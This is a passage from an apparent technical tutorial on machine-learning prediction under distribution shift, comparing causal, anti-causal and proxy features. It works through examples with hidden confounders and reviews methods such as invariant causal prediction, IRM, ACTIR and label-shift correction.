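| An intervention sets $C$ to 4 for everyone | 2 | 6 |

When $C$ is set to 4, the average of $Y$ is 4, which is what the causal predictor returns. The pooled predictor returns 6, because a $C$ of 4 went with a high $U$ in training but doesn't when $C$ is set. That error of 2 adds 4 to the risk.

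When the mean of $U$ rises, the ranking reverses for every value of $m$. Average $Y$ increases by $2m$, half directly from $U$ and half through $C$. The causal predictor captures only the half through $C$, so it falls short by $m$. The pooled predictor's coefficient on $C$ also reflects the association between high $C$ and high $U$. That association holds here, so the pooled predictor falls short by only $m/2$.

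If the variance $v$ of $U$ can also change, the risks are $1 + v + m^2$ for the causal predictor and $1.25 + (v + m^2)/4$ for the pooled one. The causal predictor has lower risk only if $v + m^2 < 1/3$. This sum is 1 in training, so the hidden confounder would have to move much closer to a constant zero.

A causal predictor protects against interventions on the feature but not against changes in the confounder. For example, hardship $U$ may confound the effect of income shortfall $C$ on benefit $Y$. A trial that pays randomly chosen households enough to bring their shortfall to a set level intervenes on $C$, so the causal predictor is the safe choice. A recession that hits the whole area changes $U$, and the causal predictor is then the worse choice.

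Updating the causal predictor for the new environment doesn't help much. The updated rule, $\mathbb{E}[Y \mid do(C=c)] = c + m$, brings the risk back down to 2, but it requires knowing $m$, and anyone who knows $m$ can use $1.5c + m/2$ instead, which has a risk of 1.5.

### Can one learn the causal predictor at all?

So far I have treated the slope of 1 as known, but nobody could find it from data on $C$ and $Y$ in the training environment alone. A direct effect of 1 with confounding gives exactly the same distribution of $C$ and $Y$ as a direct effect of 1.5 without confounding. Christiansen and colleagues give the linear model with normal noise and a single feature as a case where the causal function is not identifiable.

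One way to estimate the effect of $C$ on $Y$ despite $U$ is to use an *instrument*, a variable that affects $C$, is independent of $U$, and affects $Y$ only through $C$. A lottery that pays some households would qualify. If winners average one unit less shortfall and one unit less benefit than losers, the effect of $C$ is 1.

Arbitrarily strong interventions can also push features outside the range of the training data, where many functions that fit those data equally well give different predictions. Christiansen and colleagues show that generalisation then requires strong assumptions about the shape of the causal function. Their method, NILE, assumes that the function continues in a straight line beyond the training range. This could go badly wrong for food stamps, because if all the training households had incomes below the ceiling, a straight line would miss the drop in eligibility just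 above it.

### Invariant causal prediction

Often nobody knows which features cause the target. Peters, Bühlmann and Meinshausen proposed *invariant causal prediction* (ICP) in 2016 as a way to find out, using data from several environments. In the regression version, the steps are:

1. For each subset of the features, including the empty one, fit a regression of the target on that subset.
2. Test whether the residuals (actual minus predicted values) have the same distribution in every training environment.
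3. Keep the subsets that pass.
4. Return the features that all of these subsets have in common.

If the target's mechanism is stable and all its parents are recorded, the true set of parents is invariant, so it passes unless the test makes a mistake. When it passes, a feature that isn't a parent can't be in the final answer, because it is missing from that set. If the test wrongly rejects an invariant set at most 5% of the time, the answer contains only parents at least 95% of the time.

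It may not contain all of them, though. Kostin, Jalaldoust and colleagues (2026), in *How Useful is Causal Invariance for Domain Adaptation in Finite-Sample Settings?*, illustrate this with a toy model of skin cancer that has two causes, $X_1$ and $X_2$, and two symptoms, $X_3$ and $X_4$:

$$Y = X_1 + X_2 + \text{noise}, \qquad X_3 = Y + \text{noise}, \qquad X_4 = Y + \text{noise}.$$

Both causes and all noise terms have variance 1. The two training environments differ only in the mean of $X_1$. Every subset that contains $X_1$ is therefore invariant, and $X_1$ is the only feature these subsets share, so ICP returns $X_1$ alone. If the mean of $X_2$ is higher by $t$ in the new environment, a predictor based on $X_1$ has a risk of $2 + t^2$, while one based on both causes would have a risk of 1.

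If the training environments are all identical, every subset passes and ICP returns no features. Rojas-Carulla and colleagues point out that this makes ICP a poor tool for prediction, which was not its purpose. Their method runs similar tests but picks the passing subset with the lowest validation error, which for identical environments means all the features. However, that subset may be invariant only across the training environments. In the skin cancer model, this method would use both symptoms, although the data contain no information on whether the symptoms are stable.

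Hidden confounding causes the opposite problem, where no subset passes. If the training environments of the example model differ in the mean of $U$, none of the eight subsets of $C$, $P$ and $A$ is invariant, and with enough data ICP rejects them all. Kostin and colleagues got this result when they used gene expression data to predict the activity of one gene from nine others, a system in which they had expected many unobserved variables. The analyst at least learns from such a result that one of the premises is false, but learns very little when ICP returns nothing because too many subsets passed.

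### Invariant risk minimisation

ICP works with subsets of given features, which makes little sense for photographs, where no single pixel is a cause of anything much. *Invariant risk minimisation* (IRM), which Arjovsky, Bottou and colleagues proposed in 2019, learns its own representation of the data instead. With $\Phi$ for the representation and $w$ for the single predictor that has to be optimal in every training environment, the aim is

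$$\min_{\Phi,\, w} \sum_e R^e(w \circ \Phi) \quad \text{such that } w \text{ minimises } R^e(w' \circ \Phi) \text{ over } w' \text{ in every training environment } e.$$

The hope is that $\Phi$ will keep the information in the target's causes and drop anything whose relation to the target varies.

In the skin cancer model, IRM drops no features. When the symptoms have no offset, the best rule with all four features is $(X_1 + X_2 + X_3 + X_4)/3$. This rule is best in both training environments, because a change in the mean of $X_1$ doesn't affect how informative the symptoms are. It therefore satisfies the constraint with the lowest possible error. Kostin and colleagues note that IRM, V-REx and Group DRO all end up with the same model as pooled regression here. If the means of $X_1$, $X_2$ and $X_3$ all rise by $t$ in the new environment, the model's risk is $1/3 + t^2/9$, which grows without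 limit as $t$ increases.

A hidden confounder can make IRM fail in a different way. In the earlier example with environments $U = -2$ and $U = 2$, $Y$ rises with $C$ in each environment, but the pooled slope is $-1.4$. The best lines are $c + 6$ and $c - 6$, so a strict version of IRM, with an intercept in $w$, would not accept $C$ as a linear representation. But a common simplified version checks only whether multiplying the predictions by a constant would reduce the error in some environment. The rule $-1.4c$ passes this check despite having the wrong sign, because $-1.4$ is the best slope in both environments when there is no intercept. This may partly explain why Reddy and colleagues saw IRM fail in their simulation, though their set-up was not identical.

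### How much causal knowledge helps with limited data

All of this assumes unlimited data. Kostin and colleagues ask how much causal knowledge helps when one has many training cases and a few labelled cases from the new environment. This problem is easier than domain generalisation, but a method that uses the training environments must now outperform a model fitted to the new cases alone.

They assume that causal knowledge has narrowed the options to a list of feature subsets, each with a linear predictor fitted to the training data. One of these predictors has the lowest risk in the new environment. The important quantity is the *margin* $\Delta$, the difference in risk there between this predictor and another on the list.

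When training data are plentiful and the best candidate is close to optimal, finding it takes on the order of $\log(\text{number of candidates})/\Delta$ labelled cases, subject to a minimum that grows slightly faster than the number of features $d$. A linear regression on the new cases alone needs on the order of $d/\varepsilon$ of them to get within $\varepsilon$ of the lowest possible risk. Causal knowledge can therefore save a lot of data if one candidate is excellent and the others are clearly worse.

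The matching negative result is that no algorithm can reliably benefit from far fewer than $1/\Delta$ labelled cases. Even with two candidates and unlimited training data, any method will in some situations have a fixed chance of an excess risk of at least $\Delta/8$. The harm is limited, because a wrong choice adds little risk when the margin is too small to detect.

To see what determines the margin, suppose again that $X_1$, $X_2$ and $X_3$ in the skin cancer model shift by $t$ and that $X_4$ keeps its mechanism.

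| Features used | Risk in the new environment |
|---|---|
| Both causes | 1 |
| Both causes and the stable symptom $X_4$ | 1/2 |
| All four | $1/3 + t^2/9$ |

The predictor that uses all the features is best for shifts below about 1.22. The predictor based on the causes alone is never the best of the three, although it is just as invariant as the one that adds $X_4$. For large shifts, the gap between stable and unstable predictors grows with $t^2$, so a few labelled cases are enough to tell them apart. In simulations with eight candidate subsets, four labelled cases were too few to rule out the bad candidates at medium shifts, and eight gave a markedly lower error. At large shifts, four were enough.

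Kostin and colleagues prove the link between the size of the shift and the margin only for linear models without hidden confounders. Their selection procedure, which doesn't need that assumption, discards candidates that are too far from a regression fitted to the new cases and uses that regression if none are left. In the example model with the mean of $U$ raised by 2, the causal predictor has a risk of 6 and the pooled predictor has a risk of 2.5, so labelled cases would be evidence against the causal predictor.

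### Partial invariance in classification

If no subset of features has a fully invariant relation to the target, part of the relation may still be stable. Goddard and Xiang (2026), in *Partial Invariance for Classification under Structural Causal Models*, look for features $X_S$ such that

$$P^e(Y = y \mid X_S = x) = \rho_y\big(x, \psi^e(x)\big).$$

The function $\rho_y$ is the same in every environment, so one can learn it from the training data. The function $\psi^e$ varies, but it doesn't involve the label, so one can estimate it from unlabelled cases in the new environment. Because the method uses these cases, it is a form of domain adaptation.

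Their construction uses an effect of the target, and the mechanism producing that effect is stable. In an invented example, the target is whether a household receives food stamps and the effect is its grocery spending. At a certain income, households that receive food stamps spend an average of \$500 a month on groceries and other households spend \$400, in every state. In a new state, households at that income spend \$430 on average. If a share $p$ of them receives food stamps, then $500p + 400(1-p) = 430$, so $p = 0.3$. The \$500 and \$400 averages are stable across states, and the \$430 average comes from the new state's unlabelled data.

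This calculation doesn't require the link between income and receipt to be stable. The link may depend on a hidden confounder, and even the mechanism for receipt may change. But the confounder must not affect grocery spending directly. If hardship also lowers spending among households with the same income and receipt status, the \$500 and \$400 will differ between states. For a target with $L$ classes, the exact method needs $L - 1$ stable effects of this kind, and they must respond differently enough to the classes for the equations to have a unique solution. $X_S$ must include the other direct causes of those effects and exclude anything the target influences.

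Goddard and Xiang tested the method on simulated data in which the coefficients linking the causes to the label were between 1 and 2 in training and between $-4$ and 0 in the test environment. With two classes and one stable effect, its accuracy was about 95%, compared with about 45% for an ordinary neural network. The simulation was built to satisfy the method's assumptions, and a relation that reverses between training and test is close to the hardest case for a predictor that doesn't adapt.

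They also used measurements from a light tunnel, a tabletop device with lamps, polarisers and sensors whose causal graph is known. The task was to predict which of three brightness levels a green light had in a new environment, where the range of brightness differed from those in the two training environments. The neural-network version of their method was more accurate than all the baselines whichever environment they held out. Logistic regression and an ordinary neural network averaged at most about 50% accuracy, and only about 25% when the medium range was held out. But the experimenters had intervened directly on the target, not on its effects, so the results support the method when the target's mechanism changes but don't test it when a hidden confounder shifts.

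## Anti-causal features: predicting a cause from its effects

An anti-causal feature is an effect of the target. A doctor who infers influenza from a fever uses one, because the infection causes the fever. If all the recorded features are symptoms, a predictor restricted to causal features has no inputs and can only give every patient the same probability of influenza, its overall rate, so any better prediction has to use effects.

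### Which part of the relation is stable

Schölkopf, Janzing and colleagues (2012), in *On Causal and Anticausal Learning*, argue that $P(\text{effect} \mid \text{cause})$ is stable, because the mechanism that turns a cause into its effect should work the same way however common the cause is. In one of their examples, handwriting, a person's intention to write a 7 produces the image. If 7s become more frequent, they still look the same as before. With the image as the feature $X$ and the digit as the target $Y$, $P(X \mid Y)$ stays fixed when $P(Y)$ changes.

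$P(Y \mid X)$ changes when $P(Y)$ does. Suppose that 80% of patients with influenza have a fever, and 10% of other patients do. At a clinic where 10% of patients have influenza, 47% of those with a fever have influenza. If an outbreak raises the share of patients with influenza to 30%, that figure rises to 77%, although influenza causes fever as often as before.

### Label-shift correction

Schölkopf and colleagues therefore recommend modelling $P(X \mid Y)$ and obtaining the prediction from Bayes' rule. With a prime for the new environment,

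$$P'(y \mid x) = \frac{P(x \mid y)\,P'(y)}{\sum_{y'} P(x \mid y')\,P'(y')}.$$

An existing classifier can be adjusted for the change in $P(y)$ without retraining, by multiplying its probability for each class by $P'(y)/P(y)$ and rescaling the results so that they add up to 1.

We can estimate the new class frequencies $P'(y)$ from unlabelled cases. If 31% of patients at the clinic now have a fever and a share $p$ has influenza, then $0.8p + 0.1(1-p) = 0.31$, so $p = 0.3$. Goddard and Xiang's method does a similar calculation separately for each value of the other features.

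With more than two classes there are more unknowns, and the equations must have a unique solution. Schölkopf and colleagues therefore require that no two distributions of the cause produce the same distribution of the effect. For instance, one yes-or-no symptom can't separate three diagnoses, because a higher fever rate could mean more influenza or more of some other feverish illness.

As the earlier food-stamp example showed, the correction can do harm if $P(X \mid Y)$ has changed. Schölkopf and colleagues assume that there is no hidden confounder. A hidden variable that affects only the target, such as exposure to the virus, does not harm the correction, because it changes $P(Y)$ but not $P(X \mid Y)$. But if older patients catch influenza more often and are less likely to have a fever when they have it, a change in the age distribution changes both $P(Y)$ and $P(X \mid Y)$.

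The argument of Schölkopf and colleagues also implies that, within a single environment, unlabelled features should help to learn $P(Y \mid X)$ when the features are effects of the target, but not when they are its causes. They checked this against other researchers' published results, after sorting the datasets by causal direction themselves. In one set of regression results, unlabelled data lowered the error on all seven anti-causal datasets ($p = 0.0156$, the smallest value a two-sided test can give with seven datasets), but brought no significant improvement on nine causal datasets ($p = 0.65$). This supports the hypothesis, but the samples are small and the sorting relied on judgement.

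Data from one environment may not reveal the causal direction. *When few labeled target data suffice* (2025) shows that for linear models with normal noise, a model in which the features cause the target has an exact equivalent in which the target causes the features. The two differ only in how they respond to interventions. The choice between applying label-shift correction and leaving a predictor unchanged therefore depends on outside knowledge of the causes, or on data from several environments.

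### The example model with A alone

In the example model, $A = Y + N_A$ is the household's spending with its benefit card. In training, $Y$ has variance 6 and $A$ has variance 7, so the best rule for predicting $Y$ from $A$ is $\frac{6}{7}A$, with a risk of $6/7$.

If the mean of $U$ rises by $m$, average $Y$ and average $A$ both rise by $2m$. The prediction from $A$ rises by $\frac{6}{7} \cdot 2m$, so it falls short by $2m/7$, and the risk becomes $6/7 + 4m^2/49$. For $m = 2$ this is 1.18, compared with 2.5 for the pooled predictor based on $C$ and 6 for the causal predictor. The shift in the hidden confounder barely affects the accuracy of the prediction from $A$ because $A$ follows $Y$ closely, whatever made $Y$ change.

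This depends on how noisy $A$ is. If $N_A$ had variance 6 instead of 1, the slope would be $1/2$ and the shift would add $m^2$ to the risk, the same as for the causal predictor.

A change in how $A$ is recorded is more damaging. If the card data in a new state include fees that add $d$ to every household's figure, the prediction is too high by $6d/7$. This adds $\frac{36}{49}d^2$ to the risk, nine times as much as a shift in $U$ of the same size.

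Suppose hardship also affects spending directly, perhaps because shops have closed and households spend less of their benefit, so that $A = Y - U + N_A$. The best rule in training is then $A$ itself. Its error is $Y - A = U - N_A$, so its risk is 2 in training and $2 + m^2$ after the shift. An anti-causal feature of this kind is as vulnerable to the confounder as the causal predictor was.

| Environment | Risk with $A = Y + N_A$ | Risk with $A = Y - U + N_A$ |
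|---|---|---|
| Training | $6/7$ | $2$ |
| Mean of $U$ rises by $m$ | $6/7 + 4m^2/49$ | $2 + m^2$ |
| Same, with label-shift correction | $6/7$ | $2 + m^2/4$ |
| Records of $A$ are too high by $d$ | $6/7 + 36d^2/49$ | $2 + d^2$ |
| Same, with label-shift correction | $6/7 + d^2$ | $2 + 9d^2/4$ |

The two columns differ in whether $U$ has an arrow into $A$. Without that arrow, every path from $U$ to $A$ runs through $Y$, so $P(A \mid Y)$ is the same in every environment and the average of $A$ among cases with $Y = y$ is always $y$. With the arrow, that average is $(2y - m)/3$, which depends on $m$.

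To make the correction, the analyst estimates average $Y$ from average $A$. If $A = Y + N_A$, the two averages are equal, and the corrected rule $\frac{6}{7}A + \frac{1}{7}(\text{average } A)$ removes the effect of the shift completely. If hardship also lowers spending directly, the correction underestimates the rise in $Y$ but still moves the prediction in the right direction. After a recording error, it moves the prediction in the wrong direction, because the analyst mistakes higher records for higher benefits.

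### Backgrounds that predict the label

A photograph contains effects of the target mixed with other features. Ilse and colleagues regard recognising an animal as an anti-causal problem because the animal produces the shapes in the picture. The landscape produces other parts, such as the background colours. In their cow and camel example, the path background $\leftarrow$ landscape $\leftarrow$ country $\to$ animal is open, so the background is a proxy for the country, like $P$ in the example model. The same pixels contain both this proxy and the anti-causal features, and a pooled predictor uses both.

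Intervening on real landscapes is rarely practical, so Ilse and colleagues alter existing pictures, for example by randomly changing their colours, and train on the altered pictures with the original labels. This imitates an intervention on the background if editing a picture has the same effect as changing the background before taking it.

Ilse and colleagues choose an alteration from a list that includes brightness, hue and rotation. For each one, they train a classifier to recognise the domain from altered pictures, and they keep the alteration that makes this hardest. They acknowledge that the chosen alteration may miss some of the background features or damage features that the label causes, and that one usually can't check. Another weakness is that an alteration that disguises the animal can also score well, because animal and landscape are correlated and the animal's shape therefore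 helps to identify the landscape.

### Separating stable effects from unstable ones

Jiang and Veitch (2022), in *Invariant and Transportable Representations for Anti-Causal Domain Shifts*, try to learn which parts of the input depend on an unrecorded variable $Z$, such as the type of background, and which do not. A hidden confounder $U$ affects both $Z$ and the label $Y$. They assume that only the distribution of $U$ changes between environments, which is hidden-confounder shift. The relation between $Y$ and the part of the input that depends on $Z$ can therefore change.

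The previous section's argument for causal features allowed for arbitrarily strong interventions on any variable except the target. Jiang and Veitch allow far fewer changes, so more features can be stable, including effects of the target.

Their method, ACTIR, learns a function $g$ of the stable part and a function $h$ of the unstable part. The prediction in environment $e$, on the log-odds scale, is

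$$f^e(X) = g(X) + M^e h(X),$$

where only the linear map $M^e$ differs between environments. One can use $g$ alone in a new environment, or estimate $M^e$ there from a few labelled cases. To separate the parts without observing $Z$, the method uses the fact that under their graph $g(X)$ and $h(X)$ are independent given $Y$. Training penalises a simple measure of dependence between them. The penalty is zero whenever they are independent given $Y$, but it can also be zero when they are not, so it does not guarantee the right separation.

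In a simulation, a stable feature agreed with a binary label in 75% of cases in every environment. An unstable feature agreed in 95% and 70% of cases in the two training environments but in only 10% in the test environment. A model trained on the pooled data relied on the unstable feature and had a test accuracy of 10%. Invariant risk minimisation (IRM) and ACTIR both reached about 75%. With ten labelled test cases, ACTIR rose to 89%, close to the maximum of 90%, because it learned to use the unstable feature in reverse. IRM stayed at 74%.

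ACTIR can fail if the stable feature directly influences the unstable one, because the two are then dependent given the label. In a simulation with this structure, ACTIR without labelled test cases had an accuracy of 43.5%, while IRM had an accuracy of 69.6%.

A second weakness is that the result Jiang and Veitch cite for the best invariant predictor requires $P(Y)$ to be the same in every environment. But $U$ is a cause of $Y$, so a change in the distribution of $U$ will usually change $P(Y)$ too. They expect removing the unstable part to help even then. On VLCS, a collection of photographs in which the label frequencies vary, ACTIR was 1.5 and 2.4 percentage points more accurate than pooled training on two of the four test environments and marginally less accurate on the others. Label-shift correction could in principle deal with the rest of the problem, because the stable part depends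 on $U$ only through $Y$.

### Using unstable effects without new labels

ACTIR needs labelled cases to adapt. Eastwood, Singh and colleagues (2023), in *Spuriosity Didn't Kill the Classifier*, replace them with guesses from the stable features. They make three assumptions about the stable features $X_S$ and the unstable features $X_U$:

- $P(Y \mid X_S)$ is the same in every environment;
- $X_S$ and $X_U$ are independent given $Y$ within each environment;
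- $X_S$ carries at least some information about $Y$ in the new environment.

For each unlabelled case, the method draws a provisional label $\hat{Y}$ from the stable predictor's probabilities. Let $\epsilon_1$ be the share of true 1s that get the label 1, and $\epsilon_0$ the share of true 0s that get the label 0. One can calculate both from the stable predictor and unlabelled data. Then

$$P(Y=1 \mid X_U) = \frac{P(\hat{Y}=1 \mid X_U) + \epsilon_0 - 1}{\epsilon_0 + \epsilon_1 - 1}.$$

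In the simulation of Jiang and Veitch, with the two label values written as 1 and 0, the provisional labels are right with probability $0.75^2 + 0.25^2 = 0.625$. Among test cases with $X_U = 1$, 40% get the provisional label 1. The formula gives $(0.4 + 0.625 - 1)/0.25 = 0.1$, which is the true proportion of these cases with label 1. Although the provisional labels are wrong more than a third of the time, with enough data they can be used to recover the exact relation between the unstable feature and the target.

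The last step combines the two sources by multiplying their odds and dividing by the overall odds of $Y = 1$. If the overall odds are even, $X_S$ favours 1 at 3 to 1 and $X_U$ favours 0 at 9 to 1, the combined odds are 3 to 1 in favour of 0. The method reached 89.2% in this simulation without test labels.

In the example model with $A = Y + N_A$, the noise $N_A$ is independent, so regressing $A$ on $C$ gives the same line as regressing $Y$ on $C$. Someone with unlabelled data from an environment where $U$ has variance 4 can therefore find the correct slope of 1.8 for predicting $Y$ from $C$. With $A = Y - U + N_A$, the same regression gives a slope of 1, because $U$ then links $A$ and $C$ even among cases with the same $Y$.

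Eastwood and colleagues use an example to show why their method needs independence given the label. Let $X_S$ and $X_U$ be two fair coin tosses, coded as 1 and 0. One possible target is 1 only when both are 1, and another is 1 only when $X_S = 1$ and $X_U = 0$. Both targets have the same relation to $X_S$, and the unlabelled data are identical, so the method cannot distinguish them. The method can still work when the assumption is violated. On the type of simulated data where ACTIR failed, it reached 88.6%, possibly because the dependence is weak in the test environment.

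The assumption about $P(Y \mid X_S)$ is harder to justify under hidden-confounder shift. If $X_S$ is an effect of the target, $P(Y \mid X_S)$ changes whenever $P(Y)$ does, as in the influenza outbreak. In the anti-causal simulation, both labels were equally common in every environment, so this problem could not arise. One could correct the stable predictor for label shift before using it to make the provisional labels, but this requires $P(X_S \mid Y)$ to be stable.

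### Penalising what differs between environments

More recent work tries to limit the damage without adapting to the new environment. Saengkyongam, Gamella and colleagues (2026), in *Anti-causal domain generalization*, consider a target that causes the features and environments that disturb only the features, like the recording error $d$. For a linear predictor with coefficients $\beta$, Saengkyongam and colleagues minimise

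$$\mathbb{E}_{\text{train}}\big[(Y - \beta^\top X)^2\big] + \gamma\,\beta^\top H \beta.$$

The matrix $H$ describes how the features vary between environments, and $\gamma$ sets the strength of the penalty. Estimating $H$ requires no labels, so unlabelled data from many hospitals could supplement labelled data from a few.

When $A = Y + N_A$ is the only feature, $H$ could be the variance of $A$'s mean across environments. A penalty with $\gamma H = 5$ lowers the coefficient on $A$ from $6/7$ to $1/2$. If a recording error then shifts $A$ by $d$, the risk is $1.75 + d^2/4$. For $d = 2$ this is 2.75, compared with 3.80 without the penalty.

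But the mean of $A$ also varies between environments if the mean of $U$ does. Although the unlabelled data look much the same in this case, the distribution of $Y$ shifts too, and shrinking the coefficient with the penalty raises the risk from $6/7 + 4m^2/49$ to $1.75 + m^2$. The method therefore assumes that the distribution of $Y$ is the same in every environment, and hidden-confounder shift violates this assumption.

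Behnam and Wang (2025), in *Measure-Theoretic Anti-Causal Representation Learning*, look for a representation of the input that is independent of the environment given the label. In their example, a disease causes patterns in chest X-rays, and each hospital's protocol adds others. The representation should keep the disease patterns and drop the protocol patterns. This can work under hidden-confounder shift if enough of the image depends on the confounder only through the disease. As with any method based on a stable $P(X \mid Y)$, the final prediction still needs adjusting if the disease becomes more common.

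Behnam and Wang's reported gains are hard to judge. They report 84.4% accuracy on Camelyon17, a set of tissue images from several hospitals, against 65.5% for the best competing method. But Jiang and Veitch had reported 70.8% for pooled training and 77.7% for ACTIR on the same dataset, and Eastwood and colleagues found that all the methods they tried performed similarly once properly tuned. Behnam and Wang also report 99% on coloured handwritten digits. In the version used by the two earlier papers, random label errors limit accuracy to about 90%, so Behnam and Wang's task must be easier.

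A year later, *Structure-agnostic Causal Representation Learning* (Behnam and Wang, 2026) dropped the assumption that the problem is anti-causal. Requiring a causal feature to meet the anti-causal stability criterion can discard the information that makes it useful. For example, food-stamp recipients in rich and poor states may have different incomes simply because incomes in those states differ generally, and the criterion would then reject income as a feature. The method considers three criteria for a representation: independence from the environment given the target, a stable distribution of the target given the representation, and unconditional independence from the environment. It gives most weight to the one it can satisfy while still predicting well.

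The theory assumes that one of three causal structures generated the data, but in its clinical example, symptoms, biomarkers and vital signs each have a different structure. A hidden confounder can also violate all three criteria at once. For example, if $A = Y - U + N_A$ is the only feature, a rise in the mean of $U$ changes the distributions of $A$, of $A$ given $Y$, and of $Y$ given $A$.

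## Proxies: non-causal features that carry information about the hidden confounder

The remaining feature in the example model is $P$, the number of vacant shops near a household. $P$ helps to predict the household's benefit because local hardship $U$ affects both, although neither affects the other.

A *proxy* is a recorded feature that does not cause the target but carries information about a hidden cause of it. The anti-causal feature $A$ carries such information too, since card spending tends to be higher where hardship is worse, so the definition needs a further condition. Suppose an analyst somehow knew $U$ as well as $C$. The number of vacant shops would then be useless, because apart from $U$ it contains only its own noise. Card spending would still help, because it also reflects the noise term in the equation for $Y$. A proxy must therefore be independent of the target given the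 hidden cause and the causal features:

$$P \perp Y \mid U, C.$$

In *An Introduction to Proximal Causal Learning*, Tchetgen Tchetgen, Ying and colleagues (2020) use this condition to define one kind of proxy for a confounder, with a medical treatment as $C$. They point out that the condition cannot be tested from data because it involves the unrecorded $U$. An analyst has to argue for it from knowledge of how the feature arises.

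### Correlations created by data collection

A feature can also be correlated with the target merely because of how cases were selected for the dataset. In *Hidden in plain sight*, Rusanov, Weiskopf and colleagues (2014) studied the electronic records of 10,000 patients who had received anaesthetic services. On the scale that anaesthetists use to rate general health, the much sicker patients in class 4 had laboratory results on 5.05 times as many days as patients in class 1. A study that includes only patients with many results therefore selects sicker patients.

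This selection can make unrelated features correlated. Suppose that half of a hospital's patients are sick, half live nearby, and the two are unrelated. Nearby patients come in for check-ups, so a dataset of patients with enough results includes everyone who is sick or lives nearby. In that dataset, everyone who lives far away is sick, but only half of those nearby are, so distance predicts sickness although no hidden cause connects them. Inclusion in the data is a collider, and the analyst has conditioned on it. In a random sample of all patients, this correlation would disappear, whereas a proxy's correlation with the target would remain.

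Some features are borderline proxies. *Causal Information Splitting* (Mazaheri, Mastakouri and colleagues, 2023) cites a finding that neural networks that detect pneumonia in chest X-rays often relied on hospital-specific features, such as the metal tokens that mark the left or right side of the image. A token helps prediction if it identifies the hospital and pneumonia is more common at some hospitals than at others. It is then a proxy for the hospital's mix of patients, but only in data pooled from several hospitals, and it does not help at a new hospital with a different token.

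### A laboratory value and a postcode

The CD4 count, which doctors use to monitor HIV, measures a type of immune cell in the blood. Tchetgen Tchetgen and colleagues describe it as an error-prone snapshot of the patient's immune system. The true state of the immune system affects how the disease progresses, but the count itself probably has no direct effect on progression. However, doctors used the count to decide whom to treat, and treatment affects progression. If the data include treatment, the count can meet the condition for a proxy when predicting progression. If they don't, the count is an indirect cause of progression, and the relation between the two changes when clinics start treating every patient regardless of the count.

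The classification also depends on the target. If the target is immune status, the CD4 count is an anti-causal feature because it is an effect of the target.

A proxy's relation to the hidden cause can also differ between populations. Tchetgen Tchetgen and colleagues give the example of the Mini-Mental State Examination, a 30-point questionnaire that is an imperfect proxy for cognitive impairment. Clinicians generally take a score of 24 or less as a sign of possible impairment, but the cut-off can vary with education. A model trained on highly educated patients may therefore overestimate impairment in a less educated population.

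Laboratory tests add a further complication because someone has to order them. Doctors often order a test because they suspect an illness, and they test more often when disease is severe, as *Routine laboratory trajectories predict organ-level complications in cancer* notes. Agniel, Kohane and Weber, in *Biases in electronic health record data*, examined the records of all 669,452 patients treated at two Boston hospitals over one year. For 118 of 174 tests, the timing of the test predicted three-year survival better than its value did.

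Suppose that 10% of patients are severely ill, and that one hospital tests 80% of them and 20% of everyone else. Then 31% of tested patients are severely ill. At a hospital that tests everybody on admission, the figure is 10%, so having a result is no evidence of illness. The illness affects the blood in the same way at both hospitals. It makes sense to treat a laboratory record as two features, the value and the fact that somebody ordered the test. Both can be proxies for the illness, but the second depends on local policy. According to *On Missingness Features in Machine Learning Models for Critical Care*, resources, culture and the individual physician may influence ordering.

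A postcode predicts a household's benefit because it indicates hardship in the area. The postcode is a proxy, because redrawing postcode boundaries would not change any household's benefit. Location is an indirect cause, because moving the household to an area with a different level of hardship would change its benefit. If the programme pays more in certain postcodes, the postcode is a direct cause and therefore a causal feature.

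The direction of the arrow between the proxy and the hidden cause also matters for prediction in a new environment. In a recession, shops close, so $P$ rises with $U$, but postcodes stay the same while hardship in each of them gets worse.

### The example model with C and P

In the training environment, $U$ has mean 0 and variance 1, and $C$ and $P$ each equal $U$ plus independent noise of variance 1. These three sources of information about $U$ are equally precise, so the best estimate of $U$ is the average of 0, $C$ and $P$, which is $(C+P)/3$. The variance of its error is $1/3$. Since $Y = C + U + N_Y$, the best rule for predicting $Y$ is

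$$\hat{y} = c + \frac{c+p}{3} = \frac{4}{3}c + \frac{1}{3}p,$$

with a risk of $1/3 + 1 = 4/3$. The table compares it with the causal predictor and with the pooled predictor that uses $C$ alone.

| Environment | $c$ | $1.5c$ | $\frac43 c + \frac13 p$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training | 2 | 1.5 | $4/3$ |
| Mean of $U$ rises by $m$ | $2+m^2$ | $1.5+m^2/4$ | $4/3+m^2/9$ |
| $P$ gains extra noise of variance $w$ | 2 | 1.5 | $4/3+w/9$ |
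| $P$ rises by $d$ for everyone, $U$ unchanged | 2 | 1.5 | $4/3+d^2/9$ |
| An intervention sets $C$ to 4 for everyone | 2 | 6 | $10/3$ |

When the mean of $U$ rises by $m$, the estimate of $U$ rises by $2m/3$, so the prediction falls short by $m/3$, compared with $m/2$ without $P$. If $U$ has mean $m$ and variance $v$, the risk is $11/9 + (v+m^2)/9$ with the proxy and $5/4 + (v+m^2)/4$ without it, so the proxy lowers the risk under every shift in $U$ in this model. The causal predictor has a lower risk than the rule with the proxy only if $v + m^2 < 1/4$.

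The proxy can do harm when its own equation changes. For example, the new state might count vacant shops from old maps, which would make $P$ noisier. The extra noise adds $w/9$ to the risk, so $1.5c$ becomes the better rule once $w$ exceeds 1.5. If the mean of $U$ also rises, this threshold increases to $1.5 + 1.25m^2$.

$P$ remains informative, so the harm comes from using the old coefficients. With $w = 2$, the training rule has a risk of 1.56, slightly worse than 1.5 without the proxy. A rule refitted for the noisier proxy, $(10c + p)/7$, has a risk of 1.43. Refitting requires targets from the new environment or knowledge of how noisy the proxy has become. *Regularizing towards Causal Invariance* (2021) shows that a single noisy proxy can guard against a smaller set of shifts than the confounder itself would. The size of that set depends on the proxy's noise, which the training data do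 not identify.

When an intervention sets $C$ to 4, the average of $Y$ is 4 but the average prediction is $16/3$. This difference of $4/3$ adds $16/9$ to the risk, and the remaining variation adds $14/9$, for a total of $10/3$. The risk lies between the causal predictor's 2 and the pooled predictor's 6 because including the proxy partly adjusts for $U$, which lowers the coefficient on $C$ from 1.5 to $4/3$, closer to the direct effect of 1. If $P$ measured $U$ without noise, the coefficient would be 1, and the rule $c + p$ would have a risk of 1 in every environment except those that alter $P$ itself.

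Tchetgen Tchetgen and colleagues likewise warn that adding a raw proxy to a regression generally leaves the estimate of the causal effect biased. Two proxies can remove the bias if the analyst uses them in different roles. Suppose the data also include $P_2$, the length of the queue at the local food bank, which equals $U$ plus fresh noise of variance 1.

1. Regress $P_2$ on $C$ and $P$. The fitted values are $(C+P)/3$.
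2. Regress $Y$ on $C$ and these fitted values. The coefficient on $C$ is exactly 1.

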